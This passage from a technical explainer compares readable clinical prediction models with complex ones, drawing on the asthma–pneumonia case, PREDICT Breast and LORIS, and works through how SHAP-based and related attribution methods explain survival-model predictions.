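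The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the very care that kept these patients alive. (The error lay in reading a prediction under existing care as a prediction without it.)

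The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky and chose logistic regression. It contained the same asthma pattern, but they could change that coefficient. They could also have dealt with asthma in the neural networks, for example by removing the input and retraining, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. The readable rules had exposed only the asthma pattern. This case shows a readable model revealing a fault. It is not an example of an explanation hiding one, because nobody had published a reassuring explanation of the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues say the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, but they infer this from the rules.

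Two decades later, they fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk. The original project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma one. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. Whoever prepared the data had recorded normal heart rates as zero.

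A user can try to repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve. Deleting the asthma curve leaves the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which may reflect part of the same pattern. Redrawing it requires an estimate of the risk for asthmatic patients who do not get intensive care, and these data contain few such patients. A correct repair could also lower the model's measured accuracy, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

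The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs, which is about as many as an expert could review one by one. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of readmission to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, and they accept that no expert could examine them all. They sort the terms by how much each adds to one patient's risk, and say that often fewer than 100 matter for that patient. A clinician can then follow a single prediction, but could miss a fault like the asthma rule if it is in a term that never ranks near the top.

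### PREDICT Breast and LORIS

The breast cancer tool PREDICT Breast consists of Cox models. Version 3, released in May 2024, has separate formulas for ER-positive and ER-negative disease. The inputs include age, tumour size, grade, the number of positive nodes and the year of diagnosis.

A visible curve can help developers spot an implausible relationship, as it did with tumour size. When the developers first fitted the ER-positive model, the hazard rose with tumour size up to 7.4 cm and then fell. This could be because tumours that grow very large without spreading may be less aggressive. But only 414 women had ER-positive tumours larger than 7.5 cm, and 80 of them had died of breast cancer. The developers judged a falling risk implausible and chose a curve that levels off.

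The model's developers fixed the effects of treatment at the values from combined randomised trials instead of estimating them from their own patients. For chemotherapy, this means multiplying the hazard of death from breast cancer by 0.78. The breast cancer score in the previous section used a multiplier of 0.38, which its developers estimated from hospital records.

Version 3 predicted the number of breast cancer deaths to within 10% in two groups of English patients whose data the developers had not used to fit it. The previous version, which relied on much older data, predicted too many deaths. In the West Midlands, it put 10,053 women at moderate or high risk. Version 3 moved 3,821 of them (38%) to low risk, where doctors would usually advise against chemotherapy. Clinicians could have checked every coefficient in the previous version without discovering that it predicted too many deaths,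 because the fault was that the level of risk it assumed was out of date.

*Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival* (2026) compared the two versions in the Netherlands and found that both predicted ten-year survival accurately. The newer version generally did better, but the older one was more accurate in patients over 75, which a doctor could not have learned from either formula.

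LORIS, a newer and less proven tool, estimates the chance that a tumour will shrink under immune checkpoint blockade, a treatment that releases a brake on the immune system. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy*, built it as a logistic regression with six inputs: the number of mutations in the tumour, previous drug treatment, albumin (a blood protein), the ratio of two types of white blood cell, age and cancer type. The formula has more than six terms because it needs a separate number for each of many cancer types.

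They trained the model on 964 patients and tested it on several other groups. The largest group was 515 patients treated a year or more later at the same New York cancer center, and the model's AUC in that group was 0.75. Response rates rose steadily with the score, from below 10% in roughly the lowest tenth of patients to above 50% in the highest tenth. The score predicted survival much less well in 841 patients who had other treatments. This suggests that it reflects more than general health, although the treatments were not assigned at random.

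The data and code are public at *LORIS*, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The National Cancer Institute, whose researchers co-led the work, reports that the tool still needs larger prospective studies, which would follow patients after their scores are calculated. Until other groups test LORIS, the main evidence that it works comes from its developers, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence for optimization of immunotherapy*, still takes its accuracy figures for LORIS from the original study.

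### What readability costs in accuracy

Chang and colleagues tested a common justification for complex models, that they predict better, by comparing LORIS with a random forest that used the same six inputs. The forest had an AUC of 0.86 on the training patients, against 0.74 for LORIS. On the 515 later patients, the forest had an AUC of 0.74 and LORIS 0.75, so most of the forest's earlier lead came from fitting peculiarities of the training data.

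Kumar and colleagues saw a similar reversal. They trained six survival models on inputs known before surgery and tested them on 105 patients from the same series and 88 from an earlier trial at the same Oslo hospital. A random survival forest had the best C-index on the training data, but the Cox model had the best in both test groups. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

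In their results, the Cox model ranked the 88 trial patients at least as well as any other model, but its survival probabilities were less accurate than predicting 50% for everyone at all times. The integrated Brier score measures the average squared gap between predicted survival and what happened, so lower is better. The Cox model scored 0.43, compared with about 0.25 for predicting 50% and 0.20 for DeepSurv. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in prediction error, but they tested a simplified score that used only three time points.

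The cause may be technical, since the four models from one software library scored between 0.39 and 0.46, while the two neural networks, from another library, scored 0.20 and 0.24. Whether or not it is, nobody should quote this Cox model's probabilities to patients until the cause is found.

The survival estimates from Kumar's models were also broadly similar to those from the Basingstoke Predictive Index, an established clinical score. This comparison was exploratory, and similar estimates don't show which method is more accurate.

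A complex model can also help researchers design a readable one. Yan (2026) describes a study of falls among 220,341 Scottish adults aged 50 or over. The researchers trained a random survival forest and used SHAP to look for inputs that contributed little, inputs with curved effects and pairs that seemed to interact. They then changed a Cox model accordingly and tested it on new patients. The SHAP values don't have to be faithful for this method to work, because testing would reveal if a change based on them made the Cox model predict no better.

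The C-index rose only slightly, from 0.715 to 0.719, so the new model put about four more pairs of patients in every thousand in the right order. It used 70 parameters instead of 73. The benefit was clearer when model-building started from all 409 available inputs: the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722, and the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129.

A preprint of the study, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger gain, from 0.805 to 0.815, in a different version of the analysis, but this Cox model contained 221 interactions. A person could still calculate the formula, but no clinician could judge whether 221 interactions made sense.

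The preprint also tested the method on trial data from 686 women with breast cancer, where the C-index rose from 0.665 to 0.687. Only about 137 of them were in the test set. The reported confidence interval runs from 0.687 to 0.687, which cannot be right for so few patients, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement in oncology.

The table compares readable and complex models on patients the researchers had kept out of training. The first three rows give the AUC, and the others give the C-index.

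| Study and outcome | Readable model | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues, death from pneumonia | additive 0.858; logistic 0.843 | forest 0.846; boosting 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues, readmission | additive 0.783; logistic 0.752 | forest 0.767; boosting 0.784 |
| Chang and colleagues, response to immunotherapy | logistic 0.75 | forest 0.74 |
| Kumar and colleagues, survival, 105 patients | Cox 0.652 | forest 0.635; DeepSurv 0.631 |
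| Kumar and colleagues, survival, 88 patients | Cox 0.593 | forest 0.577; DeepSurv 0.580 |
| Yan and colleagues, falls | redesigned Cox 0.815 | forest 0.820 |
| Yan and colleagues, breast cancer | redesigned Cox 0.687 | forest 0.673 |

The best readable model is never more than 0.005 behind the best complex one. This is good evidence that readable models often perform nearly as well when the inputs are routine clinical measurements, but most of these researchers were developing readable models and had a reason to make them work well. However, on another dataset from the 1990s pneumonia project, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. The review by O'Donnell and colleagues also favoured machine learning. A team can find out which kind of model works better on its own data by training both and comparing them on new patients.

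### When inputs overlap

Coefficients become unreliable when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose a Cox model includes two yes-or-no measures of heavy lymph node involvement, A and B, which agree in almost every patient. These three versions of the model would fit the data almost equally well:

| Version | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Hazard ratio, A and B both yes | Hazard ratio, only A yes |
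|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Version 3 predicts correctly for nearly everyone, although a clinician who saw it would suspect a wrong sign because B appears to protect patients. A slightly different sample of patients could have produced version 1 or 2 instead. The three versions disagree only about the rare patients in whom A and B differ, and the data include too few of these patients to show which version is right.

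In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two inputs makes the standard errors of their coefficients about 3.2 times as large as they would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. Cox and logistic models have the same problem. A penalty that shrinks coefficients, like the one in LORIS, can shorten the formula by setting some of them to zero. When two inputs overlap, the choice of which one stays in the formula may be nearly random, so an input's absence does not show that it is uninformative.

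Developers can test for this by refitting the model on many random resamples of the patients and reporting how much each coefficient changes. Similarly, Caruana and colleagues fitted the pneumonia model 100 times and drew the variation as error bars around each curve. A reader who sees a coefficient with an unexpected sign should first check which other inputs measure nearly the same thing, and then judge their combined effect.

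### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of complex models with explanations attached, partly because the two often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables. She says interpretable models can even end up more accurate, because researchers can find and fix problems in their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

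She also argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the complex model completely, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one prediction in ten, and the user doesn't know which ones. An explanation can even reproduce the model's predictions while using different inputs. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation could use race to imitate the model's predictions, and would then give a false account of how the model made them.

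Her other reason is practical, since decision-makers often know something that is not in the data. For example, an oncologist may know that a patient has severe heart failure. With a readable formula, the oncologist can see that heart failure is not an input and that she must allow for it herself. With a complex model, she may not know whether other inputs, such as drugs or blood results, already reflect it.

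Some oncologists and computer scientists accept the benefits of readable models but do not conclude that clinicians should prefer them. The review *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions* (2023) says that machine learning can often outperform traditional statistics because it captures complex nonlinear relationships, and that many methods now give insight into complex models after training. Yan and colleagues mention a more radical position, that predictive performance should matter more than interpretability in clinical AI. If a complex model identified more of the patients who need treatment, refusing to use it would harm some of them.

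Rudin's point about faithfulness is also weaker when an explanation answers a narrow question. A summary that leaves out most of a model can still correctly show how much the model's accuracy falls without a certain blood test. The argument is strongest against explanations presented as the model's reasons for its prediction about a single patient.

Readable models are harder to build for images because one pixel of a scan has no medical meaning. A radiologist could see every coefficient in a formula that had one for each pixel and still learn nothing from it. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She maintains that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by making the models compare cases. Other developers first measure named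 features of the tissue and then put those measurements into a simple model. A clinician can follow the calculation only from the measurements onwards.

A gene-expression dataset may measure 20,000 named genes in only a few hundred patients. A penalised Cox model can reduce these to a readable list of 20. However, the expression of many genes rises and falls together, so a second sample of patients could easily produce a different list with similar accuracy. A clinician could follow the calculation but would have little basis for saying that any of the 20 coefficients was wrong.

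## Calculating feature attributions for a survival model

Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP, one of several such methods, estimates numbers called Shapley values. These values depend partly on the analyst's choices, so one prediction can have several correct sets of attributions.

### Dividing a prediction between two inputs

Suppose a model estimates the risk of recurrence from two yes-or-no factors, A and B. The risk is 10% with neither factor, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. A patient with both factors has a risk 50 percentage points higher than a patient with neither, and an attribution method has to divide those 50 points between A and B.

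One way to attribute a survival model's prediction to its factors is to reveal them one at a time and credit each with the change in the prediction that follows. A factor's credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders.

| Order | Points credited to A | Points credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

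For a model with p inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |M|! × (p − |M| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(M with j) − v(M) ]

The sum runs over every set M of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |M| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(M) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in M have the patient's values and the remaining inputs take values from a reference group. In this example, the reference group is patients with neither factor. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in M come before j. With two inputs, it is always 1/2.

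Factors A and B interact, so they add 10 and 20 points alone but 50 together, which is 20 more than the sum. The Shapley value gives each factor half of the extra 20, so the chart has a bar of 20 for A and a bar of 30 for B, with no sign of the interaction.

A second model, in which A always adds 20 points and B always adds 30, would produce the same chart. But for a patient who has B and not A, the first model predicts a risk of 30% and the second predicts 40%. So in the first model, removing A from a patient with both factors lowers the prediction by 30 points, although the chart shows 20 for A.

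### Log hazard, survival probability or survival time

A survival model can produce several outputs for one patient, and the analyst has to choose which one to explain. The Cox model from the previous section has coefficients of 0.5 for T4 and 0.8 for N2, and a baseline five-year survival of 90%. The example patient is 65 and has T4 N2 disease, and the reference patient is a 65-year-old with neither T4 nor N2.

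T4 adds 0.5 to the log hazard and N2 adds 0.8, in either order. The model predicts 90% survival with neither, 84% with T4 alone, 79% with N2 alone and 68% with both. N2 therefore lowers predicted survival by 11 points if it is added first and by 16 if it is added after T4. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −13.5 points. The value for T4, calculated the same way, is −8.5 points.

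This model has no interaction terms, but how much N2 lowers predicted survival still depends on whether the patient also has a T4 tumour. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that converting a Cox model's log hazard to a hazard or a survival probability creates interactions of this kind. Anyone who finds an interaction in a survival chart should check whether it is also present on the log-hazard scale before looking for a biological reason.

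Papers do not always state the scale of their SHAP values. *Using machine learning for predicting cancer-specific mortality in bladder cancer patients* (Dai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports SHAP totals of −0.821 and 1.027, without a unit, for two patients whose predicted five-year mortality was 31% and 74%. The totals can't be probabilities, since one is negative and the other exceeds 1. They are consistent with log odds, since −0.821 converts to 31% and 1.027 to 74%. If so, a clinician who took a bar of 0.3 on the paper's SHAP chart to mean 30 percentage points would greatly overstate the effect, because a change of 0.3 in the log odds changes a probability by at most about 7.5 points.

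The model's output can also be wrong in a way that attribution doesn't correct. Dai and colleagues required at least five years of follow-up for surviving patients but not for patients who died sooner. This tends to make the predicted mortality too high, and SHAP divides the inflated risk among the features as exactly as it would a correct one.

Other analysts explain a predicted survival time. The mean is hard to estimate because censoring hides many of the longest survival times. The median is undefined for a patient whose predicted survival probability is still above 50% when follow-up ends. In their review of survival explanations, Langbein and colleagues describe a variant called median-SHAP, which starts from the median prediction instead of the average because a few very long predicted times can make the average unrepresentative of a typical patient. However, its attributions no longer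 add up to the prediction.

### The reference group

An attribution measures how a patient differs from the reference group. In a Cox model explained on the log-hazard scale, the Shapley value of an input is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. If N2 disease has a coefficient of 0.8, its attribution for a patient who has it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 when 20% of the reference group has N2 disease, and 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32 when 60% does.

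Her prediction is the same with either reference group, but the ranking of inputs can change. Suppose 10% of patients in each reference group have T4 tumours. T4 then contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is less than N2 contributes with the first group and more than it contributes with the second. If every patient in the reference group had N2 disease, the attribution for N2 would be zero, even though the model relies on it heavily.

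The right reference group depends on the question. A surgeon who wants to know why a patient's outlook is worse than that of others having the same operation needs a reference group of surgical patients. Including people with inoperable tumours would change the comparison, and the same patient's stage might then appear to improve her predicted outlook. Two hospitals can publish different SHAP charts for an identical model simply because each used its own patients as the reference.

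### Exact and estimated values

Calculating Shapley values exactly means working through every set of inputs. Eight inputs have 256 possible sets and 20 have more than a million, and each set requires predictions for many reference patients. The fast algorithm for tree models avoids most of this work. For other models, programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

*SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to calculate the attributions. The first is to draw random orders of the inputs and average each input's credit across them, as in the table for A and B. The second is to collect the model's predictions for various sets of inputs and fit a weighted linear regression to them, in which each input's coefficient is its attribution. Sets containing very few or nearly all of the inputs get the most weight. With ten inputs, a set of one has 70 times the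 weight of a set of five.

An analyst who estimates attributions by sampling should report the number of samples and repeat the calculation with new ones. If two inputs swap places in the ranking between runs, the results don't show which matters more to the model. When inputs are correlated, the attributions also depend on whether the program fills in hidden inputs at random or from similar patients.

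### SurvSHAP(t), a curve for every input

Before 2022, the usual approach was to reduce a survival prediction to one number, such as a risk score, and apply SHAP to that. SurvSHAP(t) explains the whole predicted survival curve:

1. Choose a patient, a reference group and a list of times, normally the times at which events happened in the training data.
2. For each set of inputs, give those inputs the patient's values, take the rest from the reference group and average the predicted survival curves.
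3. At each time, calculate the Shapley values from the heights of those average curves.
4. Join up each input's values to make a curve of its attribution over time.

At every time, the attributions add up to the gap between the patient's predicted survival and the reference group's average:

S(t | x) = average S(t) + φ₁(t) + φ₂(t) + … + φₚ(t)

Krzyziński and colleagues rank the inputs by the area between each input's curve and zero, ignoring the curve's sign. They report that on simulated and medical data the method detected inputs whose effects changed over time, and that its ranking identified important inputs better than SurvLIME's did.

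These curves are easy to misread because a feature's attribution can rise and fall over time even when its effect on the hazard is constant. The table shows the attribution for N2 over time in the patient with T4 N2 disease, using invented baseline survival figures and the same reference patient as before.

| Time | Baseline survival | Attribution for N2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | −3.1 points |
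| 5 years | 90% | −13.5 points |
| 15 years | 50% | −26.3 points |
| 30 years | 5% | −2.8 points |

N2 multiplies the hazard by 2.2 at every time point. Its attribution for survival probability is small in the first year because hardly anyone has died yet, and at 30 years because nearly everyone has. To check whether the effect itself changes over time, an analyst can calculate attributions for the log hazard, where a constant effect appears as a flat line.

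### An effect that changes sign

Some effects do reverse over time. A major operation may kill some patients within weeks and save others from dying of cancer years later. Suppose a model predicts the following survival for an invented patient who has the operation, and the reference is the same patient without it.

| Year | Survival without operation | Survival with operation | Attribution for the operation |
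|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| 4 | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

The four attributions average zero, so a chart showing only their average would make the operation appear to have no effect on the prediction. SurvSHAP(t) ranks features by an area in which positive and negative attributions don't cancel out, but the area has no sign. It would rank the operation as important without showing that the harm comes first, which a patient who hopes to be alive for a family event next year would want to know.

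The year in which the sign changes also depends on whether the output is hazard or survival. During the second year, about 12% of the remaining patients die with the operation and 16% without it, so the hazard is already lower with the operation. Survival at the end of that year is still 5 percentage points lower with the operation because it also reflects the first year's deaths.

### SurvLIME and its critics

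SurvLIME works like LIME but fits a Cox model around the patient, and presents the Cox coefficients as the explanation. It works with the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over time and equals minus the logarithm of the survival probability. The steps are as follows:

1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard from the training data.
2. Generate artificial patients whose inputs are close to those of the real one.
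3. Ask the complicated model for each artificial patient's cumulative hazard over time.
4. Give more weight to the artificial patients who are most similar to the real one.
5. Find the Cox coefficients that bring the simple model's cumulative hazards as close as possible to the complicated model's.

A Cox model of this kind has one hazard ratio per input, so it can't represent the effect of the operation in the table above. The cumulative hazard with the operation is 3.2 times the cumulative hazard without it after one year, but 0.75 times after four years. Fitting a single multiplier to the figures for all four years by least squares gives 0.81, which suggests a modest benefit. Fitting it to the logarithms of the same figures gives 1.27, which suggests harm.

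The review by Langbein and colleagues makes several criticisms of the method:

- The result depends on how the program generates the artificial patients and on how quickly the weights fall with distance. SurvLIME's developers gave no justification for their weighting formula and did not compare it with others.
- The method assumes that, near the patient, each input has a straight-line effect on the log hazard that stays constant over time.
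- In the simulations, the developers used only data that followed a Cox model, and they mainly checked that SurvLIME recovered the coefficients. Those are the conditions in which a Cox approximation is bound to do well.
- They did not compare SurvLIME with other ways of explaining one patient's prediction.

Four of the review's six authors also developed SurvSHAP(t), a direct competitor, but readers can verify these points from the method's design and tests.

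Ranking inputs by their coefficients is also a problem because Krzyziński and colleagues multiply each coefficient by the patient's value and ignore the sign, so an input coded as 0 always has zero importance. A patient's lack of N2 disease would have zero importance, whereas SHAP would give it −0.16 on the log-hazard scale if 20% of the reference group had N2 disease.

A later method, SurvNAM, replaces the straight lines with curves. Langbein and colleagues raise Rudin's objection that a readable model good enough to imitate the complicated one could replace it.

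### Plotting the predictions directly

A partial dependence curve is the average, over many patients, of the individual conditional expectation curves introduced earlier.

The averaging can hide an interaction. In the example with A and B, adding A raises the risk from 10% to 20% for a patient without B and from 30% to 60% for a patient with B. If half the patients have B, partial dependence shows a rise from 20% to 40%, which the model predicts for no one. Plotting the individual curves shows the interaction, which was not visible in the SHAP chart.

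For a survival model, one can plot a predicted survival curve for each value of an input. Langbein and colleagues recommend subtracting each patient's predicted curve without treatment from the same patient's curve with treatment, because differences in baseline risk can otherwise obscure how treatment changes the prediction. In their simulation of a treatment that protects at first and harms later, the subtracted curves showed that the random survival forest had learned this reversal.

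### Gradients, interactions and repeated measurements

Recent work extends attributions to large neural networks, to pairs of inputs and to patients whose measurements change during follow-up.

*Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) uses gradients, which measure how much a network's output responds to a tiny change in an input. Its main method, GradSHAP(t), changes the inputs in small steps from a reference patient's values to those of the patient in question. At each step it multiplies each input's gradient by the change in that input, then adds up the results for each input across all the steps. It repeats this for many randomly chosen reference patients and averages the results. Starting with every input at zero would be simpler, but a blood test result of zero can itself indicate serious illness.

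The approach was tested on 10,000 simulated patients, with one input whose effect on the hazard reversed at time 2. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the reversal.) Explanations of CoxTime and DeepHit, two networks that allow effects to change over time, showed the reversal. Explanations of DeepSurv, which assumes constant hazard ratios, correctly showed no reversal, because the network had not learned one. With CoxTime, part of the changing effect was attributed to other inputs, which the researchers put down to the network's difficulty in separating them.

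GradSHAP(t) was considerably faster than SurvSHAP(t) with many inputs, and accurate even with few steps. In a test with five inputs of known strength, both methods ranked the inputs correctly, but SurvLIME did not. The researchers also applied GradSHAP(t) to a brain tumour model that combined tissue images with age, sex and two genetic features. For a 43-year-old man, GradSHAP(t) attributed an increase in predicted survival to a favourable IDH mutation at all times, though the increase was smaller at later times. Nobody knows the true contributions for a real patient, so this example illustrates the method but can't show whether its attributions are correct.

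SurvSHAP-IQ, which Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives interactions their own bars or curves. In the two-factor example, it would assign 10 points to A, 20 to B and 20 to the combination. The researchers report that it accurately recovered the interactions in several simulated survival models while its values still added up to the prediction, and they also applied it to real cancer data. The disadvantage is that the explanations can be long, because ten inputs have 45 pairs and 350 inputs have more than 61,000.

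They also prove that when only the combination of two inputs has an effect that changes over time, each input on its own can appear to have a changing effect too, even on the log-hazard scale.

Both methods treat a patient's inputs as fixed, whereas oncologists repeat blood tests and update their expectations. In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) first calculate one Shapley value for each whole series of measurements, then divide the important series into shorter and shorter periods to find which measurements influenced the prediction. This took 41–80% less computation than WindowSHAP, an earlier method for explaining predictions from repeated measurements. However, the first stage can discard a series that matters only briefly, so the researchers advise checking how the results change with the cutoff.

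In simulated data, DynSurvX's explanations came closest to the theoretical importance of the inputs when the model predicted well. This is limited evidence for DynSurvX, because a poor model has learned a different pattern, and a faithful explanation of it should differ from the true one. Nguyen and Guilloux accept that when a model performs poorly, they can't tell whether a discrepancy comes from the model or from the explanation.

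They also explained three models that predicted breast cancer survival from repeated measurements of the tumour markers CEA and CA15-3. The models predicted about equally well, but one gave most of the importance to recent measurements, another to both early and recent ones, and the third spread it fairly evenly over time. An oncologist could not conclude from any one of these explanations that recent CEA values matter most for prognosis.

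### A network trained on 38 cancers

Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) applied attributions on a much larger scale in *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*. They trained a neural network similar to DeepSurv on 15,726 patients with 38 types of solid cancer at University Hospital Essen in Germany. The network had 350 inputs, including blood results, diagnoses, treatments, mutations and measurements of muscle and fat from CT scans. Its C-index for survival was 0.762 in patients from the same hospital who were not in the training data.

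The researchers explained the network with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the network's output backwards one layer at a time, giving each unit a share based on what it contributed to the layer above. The shares that reach the inputs add up approximately to the output. They are not Shapley values, because the method does not average over the orders in which features can be added. The method does not require a reference group, although the researchers subtracted the average over all patients when they compared cancer types.

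By this measure, 114 of the 350 inputs accounted for 90% of the total relevance. The most important were C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation), the thyroid hormone fT3, the patient's general fitness, distant metastasis and the enzyme LDH. Of 8,294 pairs of inputs, 1,373 showed a statistically significant interaction. For example, high CRP raised the predicted risk more when the platelet count was low.

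The outside data came from 3,288 American patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer and contained only 18 variables, so the researchers could test only some of their findings.

| Finding | Result in the outside data |
|---|---|
| Average slope linking each marker to its contribution | Strong agreement for the shared markers (correlation 0.9) |
| Interactions between pairs of markers | Moderate agreement for the shared pairs (correlation 0.59) |
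| The list of 114 key inputs | Not tested |
| Differences between cancer types | Not tested |
| Contributions for individual patients | Not tested |

The interaction result is based on only about 15 of the 1,373 pairs found in Essen, judging by the reported correlation of 0.59 and P value of 0.021. The slopes also agreed closely with hazard ratios from Cox models that used one marker at a time. This agreement is reassuring about the average patterns, but it provides little support for the individual explanations, which Keyl and colleagues consider the main advantage of their approach.

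One of the paper's example patients had high CRP, but the explanation did not show it lowering the patient's predicted survival, possibly because the patient also had a high platelet count and low urea. A doctor still has to investigate the high CRP, whatever its effect on the survival estimate, because it could indicate an infection.

Keyl and colleagues also plot the importance of each marker "during disease progression". They order the patients who died by how long they survived, so the plots compare different people rather than following anyone over time. Like DeepSurv, their network could not have learned an effect that reverses during follow-up.

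Some contributions make no medical sense as causes. For example, gastritis lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suggest that doctors may have recorded such minor diagnoses mainly in patients without a life-threatening condition. They also advise particular caution about the contributions of treatments, which are subject to confounding by indication.

### What a correct calculation guarantees

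Correctly calculated Shapley values always add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference group's average prediction. Checking this sum is a weak test on its own, because a program that credited the whole difference to age would also pass. The accuracy measure in the comparison of GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) tests only this sum. Shapley values must also be equal for two inputs with identical effects on the prediction, and zero for an input that never changes the average prediction. When two models are added together, their Shapley values must add too. Only one way of dividing the difference among the inputs satisfies all these rules.

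The division is unique only after the analyst has chosen the output, the reference group and the way of filling in hidden inputs. For the patient with T4 N2 disease, a complete statement would be that her predicted five-year survival is 22 percentage points lower than that of a 65-year-old with neither T4 nor N2 disease, and that N2 accounts for 13.5 of those points. At one year, N2 accounts for only 3.1 points in the same comparison.

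## Testing whether an attribution shows what the model relies on

Two models can give every patient the same prediction while using different inputs. SHAP charts don't always show this difference, even when they are calculated correctly, so a reviewer usually has to change the inputs and rerun the model to find out what it relies on.

### Two markers that are always equal

Suppose blood markers A and B are equal to each other in every patient. Model 1 uses A as the risk score, while Model 2 adds half of A to half of B. If a patient's markers are both one unit above average, each model gives her a score one unit above average.

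Interventional SHAP is one of the two main ways SHAP programs can fill in hidden inputs. It takes the hidden marker's value from randomly chosen reference patients, regardless of the known marker's value, which breaks the correlation between the two markers. For a model that is a weighted sum, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an input's attribution as its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average.

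Conditional SHAP fills in the hidden marker using patients whose known marker is similar to this patient's. Anyone whose A is one unit above average also has a B one unit above average, so revealing either marker determines the prediction. The first marker revealed gets credit for the whole unit and the second gets none, so each gets half a unit on average over the two possible orders.

| | Interventional SHAP: A | Interventional SHAP: B | Conditional SHAP: A | Conditional SHAP: B |
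|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (A only) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 (half of each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Conditional SHAP gives B half the credit in model 1, which never uses B. If a hospital laboratory's machine for marker A started to read one unit too high, model 1's scores would rise by one unit and model 2's by half a unit. The interventional values match those changes, but the conditional values are the same for both models.

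### True to the model or true to the data

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the two main positions in the disagreement over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and they recommend the interventional one for almost all purposes. They mean causes of the model's output, not of the disease. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management, object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs.

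The objection to combining values from different patients is stronger for a random forest than for a weighted sum. If a program combines one patient's 60 mm tumour with another patient's stage code for tumours under 20 mm, the forest still returns a prediction, even though it had no such patients to learn from. The attribution then depends partly on predictions that nobody has reason to trust.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the application. One of its tests used a model of loan defaults and measured how far applicants could lower their predicted risk by setting an input to its average. The interventional version was the better guide, as *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) recounts. The other application used gene expression in patients with a blood cancer to learn about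 biology. There, the conditional version identified more of the variables that truly mattered, according to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023).

The interventional version is better for finding out what a model relies on, though some of its test patients may combine feature values that no real patient could have. A paper that says only that it "used SHAP" doesn't identify which version it used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a catalogue by Sundararajan and Najmi that lists four definitions of the Shapley value for explaining models.

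Partial dependence curves have the same weakness, because they also combine values from different patients. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with two highly correlated inputs that had equal and opposite effects on the hazard. They trained a random survival forest on the data, and predicted survival varied by less than 20 percentage points along either input's partial dependence curve, although both true effects were strong.

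Accumulated local effects, another kind of plot, recovered both effects. This method divides the input's range into narrow intervals and, in each one, uses only the patients whose real value lies there. It changes their value from one end of the interval to the other, averages the resulting changes in prediction and adds up the averages along the range. Because each value changes only slightly, few of the altered patients are unrealistic.

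### A kidney test that looks protective

A model can also rely on an input that has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose a serum marker rises with tumour burden, which determines the outcome, and with poor kidney function, which does not affect the outcome. Creatinine, a routine blood test, measures only kidney function. The best model subtracts creatinine from the marker to isolate the tumour burden, which makes creatinine a suppressor variable.

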